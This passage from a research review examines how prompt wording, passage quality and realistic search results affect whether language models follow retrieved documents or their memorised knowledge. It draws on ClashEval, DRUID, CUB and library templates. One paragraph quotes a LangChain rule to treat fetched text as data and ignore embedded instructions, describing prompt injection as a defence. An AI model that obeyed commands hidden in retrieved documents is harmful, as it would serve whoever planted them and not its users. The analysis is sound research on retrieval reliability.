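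Xie and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the quality of the passages. Their best evidence is that the same models mostly kept to memory when a passage had a swapped name but mostly followed a freshly written passage. When they showed the models two fluent false passages about a PopQA question, the memorisation ratios ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. But Vicuna-7B had a ratio of 44.9% on StrategyQA, so the models didn't always follow fluent passages.

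The swapped passages in the 2023 experiment were unusually easy to doubt. The researchers took the text that each model had written to support its own answer and replaced only exact matches of the correct name, so the rest of the text still supported the original answer. Longpre and colleagues altered existing articles instead, so the gap between swapped and fluent text in the 2023 experiment may not apply to their 2021 passages.

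Sun and colleagues argue that differences between tasks explain findings that otherwise look inconsistent. This works well for comparing a passage-only instruction with an own-knowledge instruction. It is less helpful here, because both papers gave models a question and a passage to answer from. When all the evidence contradicted the model's memory, Xie and colleagues' prompt explicitly invited it to use its own knowledge. If anything, this should have produced more memorised answers, yet the models still followed the fluent passages. The invitation may, however, have made the models more likely to keep their memorised answers when names were swapped.

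The wording of the prompt can produce either result from swapped passages. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, changing only the template lowered text-davinci-003's ratio from 35.2% to 9.1%. The lower figure is within the range that Xie and colleagues report for fluent passages on PopQA. But wording can't explain the difference Xie and colleagues found between swapped and fluent text, because they used the same instruction for both.

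Passage quality therefore has the best direct support as an explanation for the results within the 2023 paper. The gap between the two papers probably also reflects how the 2021 models were trained and how familiar their test questions were. Researchers could measure how much each factor contributes by giving the older T5 models fluent passages and the newer models the original swapped ones, using the same questions. Jeripity Venkata also favours passage quality as the explanation but acknowledges testing only single assertive sentences, so those experiments don't help decide between the explanations.

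### Patterns that survive a change of wording

Researchers often compare two conditions or two models under the same prompt, and a shift that affects both equally cancels out. The difference could then be informative even if the individual scores were arbitrary. So a 95-point shift from a few words isn't enough by itself to dismiss the whole literature as an artifact of prompts.

Sun and colleagues defend their results in this way. Mistral-7B's own-knowledge scores support this defense, because they ranked the four kinds of passage in the same order under weak, neutral and strong wording.

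The defence is weaker for their other results. There is no breakdown by passage for OLMo2-7B, the model whose level changed most, so the claim that patterns hold when the prompt changes is untested on that model. Mistral's passage-only pattern also differed between the two experiments.

The three instruction strengths are also fairly similar prompts, since all of them tell the model to use the passage. Opposite instructions are a harder test. The effect of adding reasons held almost completely under them, but the ranking of Gemini and DeepSeek did not hold in the same kind of test. Each claim has to be checked separately, because a pattern that holds across three ways of saying "use the passage" may not hold when the instruction tells the model to use a different source.

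Claims about mechanisms need a separate check, because a mechanism can be stable even when levels change. The direction that Minder and colleagues found inside Llama worked with and without a written instruction, even though the model's answers changed completely. But some attention heads changed roles between short and fluent passages, so we can't assume that a mechanism is stable.

### Reporting results over several prompts

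Researchers had raised concerns about single-prompt tests before most of these studies appeared. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied superficial formatting such as spacing and punctuation, and found differences of up to 76 accuracy points in Llama-2-13B. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models with many paraphrases of the instructions and found that the wording changed both scores and rankings. Both papers argued for evaluating models over a range of prompts, though neither was about knowledge conflicts.

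Some recent studies routinely vary the prompt wording. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests every small model with three versions of the opening instruction for each task. The question, the passage if there is one, the required answer format and the final "Answer:" stay the same, so any difference between versions comes from the instruction line. However, the results still depend on the fixed parts. For example, a conflict test that used three instructions, each followed by "Q:" and "A:", would not show what happens when the model has to finish a sentence.

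Fouilhé and colleagues varied the wording of the question, testing all 31 models with five templates. They mainly reported the largest difference between templates for each model. The same data could also show whether larger models give more memorised answers under every template, which would be more useful for judging their conclusion about model size.

An average over prompts is not enough to compare models, because it can make two models that behave very differently look the same. Across the five prompts in the first table, Gemini's mean passage-following rate is 80.5% and DeepSeek's is 80.1%, although the items and scoring differ somewhat between the prompts. The average also depends on which prompts the experimenter includes. Without the own-knowledge instruction, Gemini would be well ahead.

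Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing a table of results for every model under every prompt. To support a claim about the direction of an effect, they can calculate the effect separately for each prompt and report how often its sign is the same, along with any rates too close to 0% or 100% to show a difference. They should also separate facts the model knows from those it doesn't, since making this distinction alone reversed the effect of model size.

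Agreement across a handful of prompts is still limited evidence. If an effect were equally likely to come out positive or negative under each prompt, independently of the others, the chance that k prompts would all agree is

2 × (1/2)^k

If each prompt were equally likely to support either of two opposite conclusions, three independent prompts would all agree by chance 25% of the time, and five would agree about 6% of the time. Three paraphrases of one instruction are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the 25% figure suggests. Five prompts that differ in the instruction, the question form and the chat format would test a claim more rigorously than twenty rewordings of the same sentence.

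## Laboratory prompts compared with deployed retrieval prompts

A conclusion that holds under many laboratory prompts may still not apply to deployed retrieval systems, where developers write the instructions and a search step picks the documents. Developers can start from a template in a software library, so the libraries' documentation is a reasonable place to find examples of these instructions.

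### Templates in software libraries

LlamaIndex is an open-source library for connecting language models to collections of documents. Its *Completion Prompts Customization* page shows the default prompt. The prompt begins with the retrieved text, followed by the passage-only instruction "Given the context information and not prior knowledge, answer the query", the user's question and the word "Answer:". For chat models, the library includes this instruction in both the system prompt and the user's message.

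The system prompt also forbids the model from mentioning the documents or using phrases like "Based on the context". This rule may make answers read more smoothly, but a model can hardly report a conflict between a document and its memory without mentioning the document. Researchers could easily test whether the rule makes models report fewer conflicts.

In the example on LlamaIndex's *Completion Prompts Customization* page, the only document is an essay by the investor Paul Graham and the question is "Who is Joe Biden?" With the default prompt, GPT-4o mini replied that the information contained no details about Biden. That prompt bans prior knowledge but doesn't say what to do when the answer is missing, so the ban was evidently enough to stop the model from answering from memory. With a second template, which also tells the model to use its "own knowledge", it wrote a short biography. The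 biography describes Biden's presidency as still under way, although it ended in January 2025, which shows how a memorised answer can go out of date. An older copy of the page added that the model could answer on its own if the context wasn't helpful. Neither version covers a document that is relevant but contradicts the model's memory.

Another default, LlamaIndex's *defaultTreeSummarizePrompt*, is for combining information from several sources. It also rules out prior knowledge but gives no guidance for sources that disagree. A third default is for new text that arrives after the model has written an answer. The model must either rewrite the answer or repeat it, and the chat version ends with "When in doubt, just repeat the original answer." This is a little like the reminders of an earlier answer in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, except that here the earlier answer came from another document.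 If two documents disagree, the rule seems to favour the one the model read first.

Some templates are less strict. LlamaIndex also has an example in which the only instruction is to answer "given this information", with no ban on other knowledge. A LangChain tutorial's sample system prompt for a model with a search tool includes instructions to use the tool "to help answer user queries" and to "say that you don't know" if the retrieved text contains nothing relevant.

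The LangChain prompt also includes an instruction to treat fetched text "as data only" and ignore any instructions inside it. This defends against prompt injection, in which someone hides commands for the model in a document. It doesn't specify whether the model should accept the document's factual claims as true, so a model could follow the instruction by ignoring a hidden command and still repeat a false date from the next sentence.

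Splunk, which sells software-monitoring tools, advises developers to use stronger wording. Its improved prompt has "STRICTLY" and "DO NOT" in capitals, rules out all outside knowledge, and supplies a fixed sentence for the model to give when the answer is missing. This prompt is a recommendation, not a default. Similar capitals had mixed effects on the two small models that Sun and colleagues tested.

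The table groups these prompts by the source they favour. Some belong in two rows because a passage-only prompt can also allow the model to abstain.

| Kind of instruction | Example wording | Closest laboratory condition |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | "not prior knowledge" | Passage-only instruction |
| Passage preferred | "Given this information" | The attributed phrase "based on the given text" |
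| Permission to abstain | "say that you don't know" | Tests with unanswerable questions |
| Free judgement | "also using your own knowledge" | The balanced prompt, which asks for the answer the model believes correct |
| No source named | None of these templates | A passage and a question with no instruction |

These examples don't show how often developers use each kind. A developer can replace a LlamaIndex default with a few lines of code, as the Biden example does. In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues cite more than 800,000 downloads, as of March 2024, for the two libraries whose prompts they imitated. But one developer may download a library many times without releasing a product, and the count doesn't show which template developers kept.

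### Laboratory conditions without a counterpart

Several laboratory conditions have no equivalent among these templates. None of the templates tells the model to ignore the documents, presents the documents as Bob's opinions, adds solved examples with false answers, or ends on an unfinished sentence such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Such conditions are still useful for finding out what a model can do or how it chooses a source, but they are poor guides to how often a deployed system repeats false information from a document.

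The prompt with only a passage and a question doesn't resemble the library templates, but it is very similar to what a user writes when pasting an article into a chatbot and asking about it. The question-and-answer form from the capitals tests is also similar to LlamaIndex's plain default, which ends with "Query:", the question and "Answer:". The library uses that version on its own only for models without a chat format.

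Newer retrieval systems differ from laboratory tests in when they search, as well as in how their prompts are worded. LangChain distinguishes a chain, which always searches once before answering, from an agent, which searches only when the model determines that a search is needed. An agent that names the capital of Poland without searching never receives the false passage. If models tend to search when they are uncertain, conflicts in these systems will mostly involve facts that the model can't recall reliably. Many laboratory tests instead include only facts that the model can recall without a passage.

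The documents may also pass through several prompts. In one design from LangChain's current guide, the main agent saves each piece of fetched text to a file, other agents read the files and write summaries, and the main agent answers from the summaries. The summaries could leave out a conflict before the main agent has seen both sides. In another design, a grader checks whether the draft answer agrees with the fetched documents, and the agent revises the draft until it passes. If a document is false, this check could lead the agent to change a correct draft to match it. Tests with one passage and one prompt don't measure either effect.

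### A prompt modelled on the libraries

*ClashEval* was an early attempt to use realistic prompt wording. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects and based their standard prompt on prompts from LangChain and LlamaIndex. Its main instruction was "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question." This tells the model to use the passage but doesn't forbid other knowledge, so it is less strict than LlamaIndex's current default.

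Wu and colleagues took real documents and changed the answers in them by varying amounts. They multiplied drug doses by factors from 0.1 to 10 and replaced names with versions that ranged from believable to comical. Models followed a document less often the further its answer was from their own. For example, without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. It adopted a document's figure of 45 mg but kept its own answer when the document's figure was 300 mg.

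When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus followed the document least often of the six models, on 31.3% of items, and GPT-3.5 most often, on 62.6%. GPT-4o followed it on 60.8%. Wu and colleagues warn that they included far more errors than a normal search would return, so these rates don't measure how often deployed systems go wrong. All six models are now well out of date.

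GPT-4 was also tested with two further prompts. The strict one told the model to adhere absolutely to the document and exclude previous knowledge. The loose one told it to consider the document but "use your reasonable judgment" based on what it knew about the subject. Under the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often than under the strict one, and the rate fell more steeply as its confidence in the memorised answer rose. This is a sensible response to both prompts, because confidence ought to affect the answer when the model is asked for judgement but not when it is told to follow the document regardless.

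In a separate comparison, they added four more documents to each prompt, chosen for their similarity to the question.

| Model | False document followed when memory was right, one / five documents (%) | Accuracy with a correct document, one / five documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.2 / 38.3 | 94.1 / 92.2 |
| Claude Opus | 28.7 / 23.7 | 93.9 / 84.3 |

GPT-4o mostly returned to its memorised answer, giving it on 53.5% of these items, up from 35.5%. Claude Opus gained less protection and lost almost 10 points of accuracy when the original document was correct. The extra documents may sometimes have contained the true answer, so length alone may not explain the change. Still, a test with one document would have overstated how often GPT-4o repeats an error that appears in one of five documents.

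### Real claims and real search results

*ClashEval* still used altered documents. To find out what a search returns without such alterations, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built the DRUID dataset in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They took 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had assessed, searched for each one on Google and Bing, and used a ranking model to pick the most relevant passages. They also included the summary from the original fact-checking article. This gave 5,490 pairs of a claim and a piece of evidence. Human annotators judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient.

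| Annotators' judgement | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refutes the claim | 1,760 | 32% |
| Supports the claim | 909 | 17% |
| Relevant but insufficient | 2,730 | 50% |
| Not relevant | 91 | 2% |

Half of the evidence therefore didn't settle the claim. Conflict tests usually leave out such evidence because each of their passages has to state a clear answer.

Hagström and colleagues also conclude that conflicts with the model's memory are rarer in real evidence than in synthetic sets. They had Llama 3.1 8B judge each claim without evidence, then compared its verdict with the evidence. The verdict conflicted with 97.4% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 71.2% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA, from Xie and colleagues' 2023 study, compared with 58.1% of the supporting evidence in DRUID.

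That is lower, but 58.1% is not rare. It amounts to about 528 pairs, or 10% of the collection. The overall rate is low mainly because so little of the evidence supports a claim. Conflicts with refuting evidence would add to it, but at most 49% of all pairs could be conflicts, because only 2,669 pairs take a clear stance.

DRUID is also not a sample of ordinary questions. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that people dispute, and one of the seven sources consists of territorial disputes. About 41% of the evidence came from fact-checking sites, which often state a verdict more directly than ordinary web pages do. Conflicts may well be less common when people ask a chatbot about opening hours or software errors. But documents do often disagree, at least on disputed claims. For 451 of DRUID's 1,329 claims (34%), one piece of evidence supported the claim and another refuted it.

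### Measuring the use of evidence

Hagström and colleagues designed a new measure because some earlier ones could count changes that had nothing to do with the evidence, and others gave scores that were hard to compare. They ran each model with and without the evidence and recorded the probabilities of three answers: "True", "False" and "None", the last for cases the model can't decide. For each answer, with P₀ the probability without the evidence and P₁ the probability with it, they calculated

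change = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀) if the probability rose

change = (P₁ − P₀) / P₀ if it fell

A rise therefore counts as a share of the largest possible rise, and a fall as a share of the largest possible fall. The score, which they call accumulated context usage (ACU), is

ACU = (change in the right answer − changes in the two wrong answers) / 3

where "right" means the answer that the evidence supports. It should run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that the model moved away from the evidence.

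In one example, the claim places the Danish Outdoor Council's headquarters in Perth, and the evidence gives Copenhagen. Llama's probability for "False" rose from 0.69 to 0.84, which is 48% of the possible rise. "None" fell by 12% of its value and "True" by 93%. These three changes add up to 1.53, and dividing by three gives 0.51. The paper lists 1.51 for this example, so its score seems to leave out the division. The published averages probably leave it out too. If they included it, Llama's average on CounterFact (0.74) would be higher than its divided score on any of the examples chosen to show good results. If the averages do leave it out, the maximum score is 3 instead of 1, but comparisons between scores are unaffected.

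On the synthetic sets, models used supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and they often moved away from the answer that refuting evidence supported. On DRUID, they rarely did this and also used supporting evidence less. Individual features of the evidence, such as its length or similarity to the claim, predicted little about how much models used it, although both models followed refuting evidence more when it came from a fact-checking site. Hagström and colleagues suggest that fact-checking articles combine several persuasive features, including assertive language and direct discussion of the claim.

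Comparing the collections required turning the synthetic questions into claims for the model to verify, so the new format may have caused the differences. A check using Pythia 6.9B on CounterFact found that removing particular attention heads had much the same effect whether the model was completing a sentence or judging a claim. This is evidence against attributing all conflict results to the prompt format, because the internal mechanism apparently stayed the same despite a large change in the task. However, the check used only one model and one set of single-sentence conflicts, and it doesn't establish that models follow the passage equally often in the two formats.

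Their results varied with the prompt, which is a reason for caution about the levels they report. They tried about 21 prompts on 390 DRUID pairs, and those with three solved examples worked best. The table compares results from the chosen prompts with those from a simpler prompt without examples, averaged over all kinds of evidence.

| Model and collection | ACU, chosen prompt | ACU, no examples |
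|---|---|---|
| Llama, DRUID | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Llama, CounterFact | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Llama, ConflictQA | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, DRUID | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Pythia, CounterFact | −0.05 | 0.32 |
| Pythia, ConflictQA | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Of the three collections, Llama scores highest on DRUID with the main prompt but lowest on it when the prompt has no examples. The paper's claim that synthetic data inflate the use of evidence therefore doesn't hold for Llama's overall average under the main prompt, though it does hold for supporting evidence alone. Choosing the prompts using DRUID pairs may also have favoured DRUID.

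The wording of the question also changed. Llama's chosen prompt asks whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim, while the simpler one asks whether the claim is true or false based on the evidence. A model can answer the first question without taking a position on the claim, as it can with the question about Bob's opinion. Because the solved examples and the question changed together, it is unclear which raised the score. Here too, the level changed more than the pattern, as the relationships between ACU and the features of the evidence stayed largely the same under both prompts.

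### Better prompts on synthetic and realistic data

The *CUB* benchmark compared seven ways of changing how models use documents, testing them on CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID. Hagström and colleagues got large gains on CounterFact from better prompts, further training, and a method that suppresses attention heads associated with memory, but these gains did not carry over to Natural Questions or DRUID. A developer who chose a prompt for its CounterFact score would probably see less improvement on real documents.

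The bare default prompt for CounterFact accounts for part of this gap, but the tasks also differ. Many of the "conflicting" items in the DRUID part of *CUB* have insufficient evidence, so the right response is to abstain, and a prompt that makes a model copy from the passage can't help.

Some correlations also differed between datasets. On conflicting CounterFact items, models that gave their memorised answer a higher probability followed the passage less often (a correlation of −0.44). The same correlation was close to zero on Natural Questions (0.09) and slightly positive on DRUID (0.26). In the Qwen models, post-training correlated with following the passage less often on CounterFact (−0.36) but with better performance on conflicting DRUID items (0.40), perhaps because post-trained models are better at abstaining. Findings about memory or post-training from tests that use single false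 sentences may therefore not apply to retrieved documents, even with a good prompt.

Averaged across all kinds of passage, each method improved results on the two realistic collections by close to zero, because methods that helped with conflicts tended to do harm when the passage was irrelevant. Prompting was among the steadier methods, as was a procedure in which separate model calls judge whether the passage is relevant and whether the answer is faithful to it. This procedure, which somewhat resembles LangChain's design with a grader, clearly helped models ignore irrelevant passages but did little for conflicts. *CUB* gave models only one document at a time, so it can't show how any of these methods handle search results that disagree.

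### Two passages that disagree

In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues gave each model two passages, one that agreed with its memorised answer and one that contradicted it. The prompt's instructions were to give a response reflecting "all given contexts", even if that meant including contradictory information, and the model had to select both answers from four options. LlamaIndex's template for several sources provides less guidance, since it doesn't mention contradictions.

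The scores below are F1, a measure that gives partial credit for selecting only one of the two answers.

| Model | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.2 | 54.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 43.3 | 46.3 |
| OLMo2-13B | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.7 | 66.6 |

These scores look better than they are. A model that always picks exactly one of the two correct answers has perfect precision (everything it selected was right) and a recall of one half (it found half of the right answers). Its F1 is

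2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.667

or about 67 on this scale. GPT-5.2's scores are therefore compatible with a model that almost never reports both answers. For some of the open models, stricter scoring confirms the problem. With a plausible contradiction, Mistral-7B selected exactly the two right answers on 0.2% of items, OLMo2-13B on 0.4% and OLMo2-7B on 1.1%.

Every model scored higher when the contradiction was implausible. Sun and colleagues infer that models don't necessarily rely more on a passage when it is more plausible. For Mistral-7B, however, the gap between the two scores depends on the prompt's wording. It was 13.2 points in the main experiment, 5.0 with weak instructions and 1.4 with neutral ones. With strong instructions, Mistral scored slightly higher on plausible contradictions (57.2 compared with 55.5).

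The two-passage test is closer to a working system than a prompt with a single false sentence, but it always includes one conflict and exactly two relevant passages per question. A real search might return five passages that agree, or three that don't contain the answer. The test also uses multiple-choice answers, while users normally see free-form ones.

### Separating the wording from the documents

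A deployed system differs from a laboratory test in its instructions, the style of its passages, the number of documents and the frequency of conflicts. To measure the effect of the instructions, an experimenter has to keep the other three fixed. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) come close to this in *When Context Misleads*, where they gave five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters the same questions and documents under two instructions. The strict instruction was to answer according to the documents. The truth-seeking instruction described the documents as possibly misleading and asked for the factually correct answer where they conflicted with world knowledge.

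They used six collections. In three, documents supporting the right answer were mixed with irrelevant ones as distractors. The other three had synthetic conflicts. These figures are averages of their published results over the models and collections.

| Measure | Strict instruction | Truth-seeking instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the documents were correct | 81.9% | 81.6% |
| Passage answers when the documents were false | 80.6% | 57.9% |

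When the documents were correct, the instruction made almost no difference. When they were false, the truth-seeking instruction lowered the passage-following rate by about 23 percentage points. That is a large effect from wording alone, but the models still repeated the false answer more often than not. They gave the true answer on only 25.8% of these items, though they could often answer correctly without documents. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, gave the correct answer to 92.8% of the CounterFact items with no document and 36.0% with the false sentence in the prompt.

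Jin and colleagues then changed how the models choose each word. Their method compares the model's predictions with and without the document, then shifts the output towards one or the other depending on which instruction the model was given and how confident each prediction is. Under the truth-seeking instruction, this raised true answers on the conflict items to 58.3% and cut passage answers to 22.5%, but scores fell by a few points when the documents were correct. The models therefore had much usable knowledge that they had not used when given the written instruction alone.

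The 23-point difference matters more in practice when conflicts are common. If, for example, a system retrieves a passage that contradicts the model's memory for 2% of questions, switching the instruction would change whether the model follows the passage in about 0.5 of every 100 answers (0.02 × 23). The same switch could have a larger effect on questions whose documents don't contain the answer. In DRUID, half of the individual pieces of evidence were insufficient, though a system that fetches several pieces may find the answer in another one. For many developers, an instruction's effect on abstention could therefore matter more than its effect on conflicts.

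The experiment by Jin and colleagues doesn't include cases with insufficient evidence or naturally occurring conflicts. Its correct and false documents also come from different collections, so the difference between the two rows of the table isn't entirely due to whether the documents were correct. None of its five models is close to the current frontier.

A decisive test would combine each prompt with each kind of document. For every question, it would use a retrieval library's default prompt that tells the model to answer only from the passage, the same prompt with permission to abstain, a prompt that lets the model use its own judgement, and a prompt with no instruction. Each prompt would be paired with a one-sentence falsehood, a fluent false passage and real search results, using either one document or five. The real results would keep their natural mix of correct, false and insufficient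 evidence, and the experimenter would record beforehand which answers the model knows. If the rate at which the model follows the passage changed mainly with the prompt, the laboratory's wording would be the main reason its results don't transfer to deployed systems. If the rate stayed much the same across prompts but dropped with real search results, the artificial passages would be the bigger problem.
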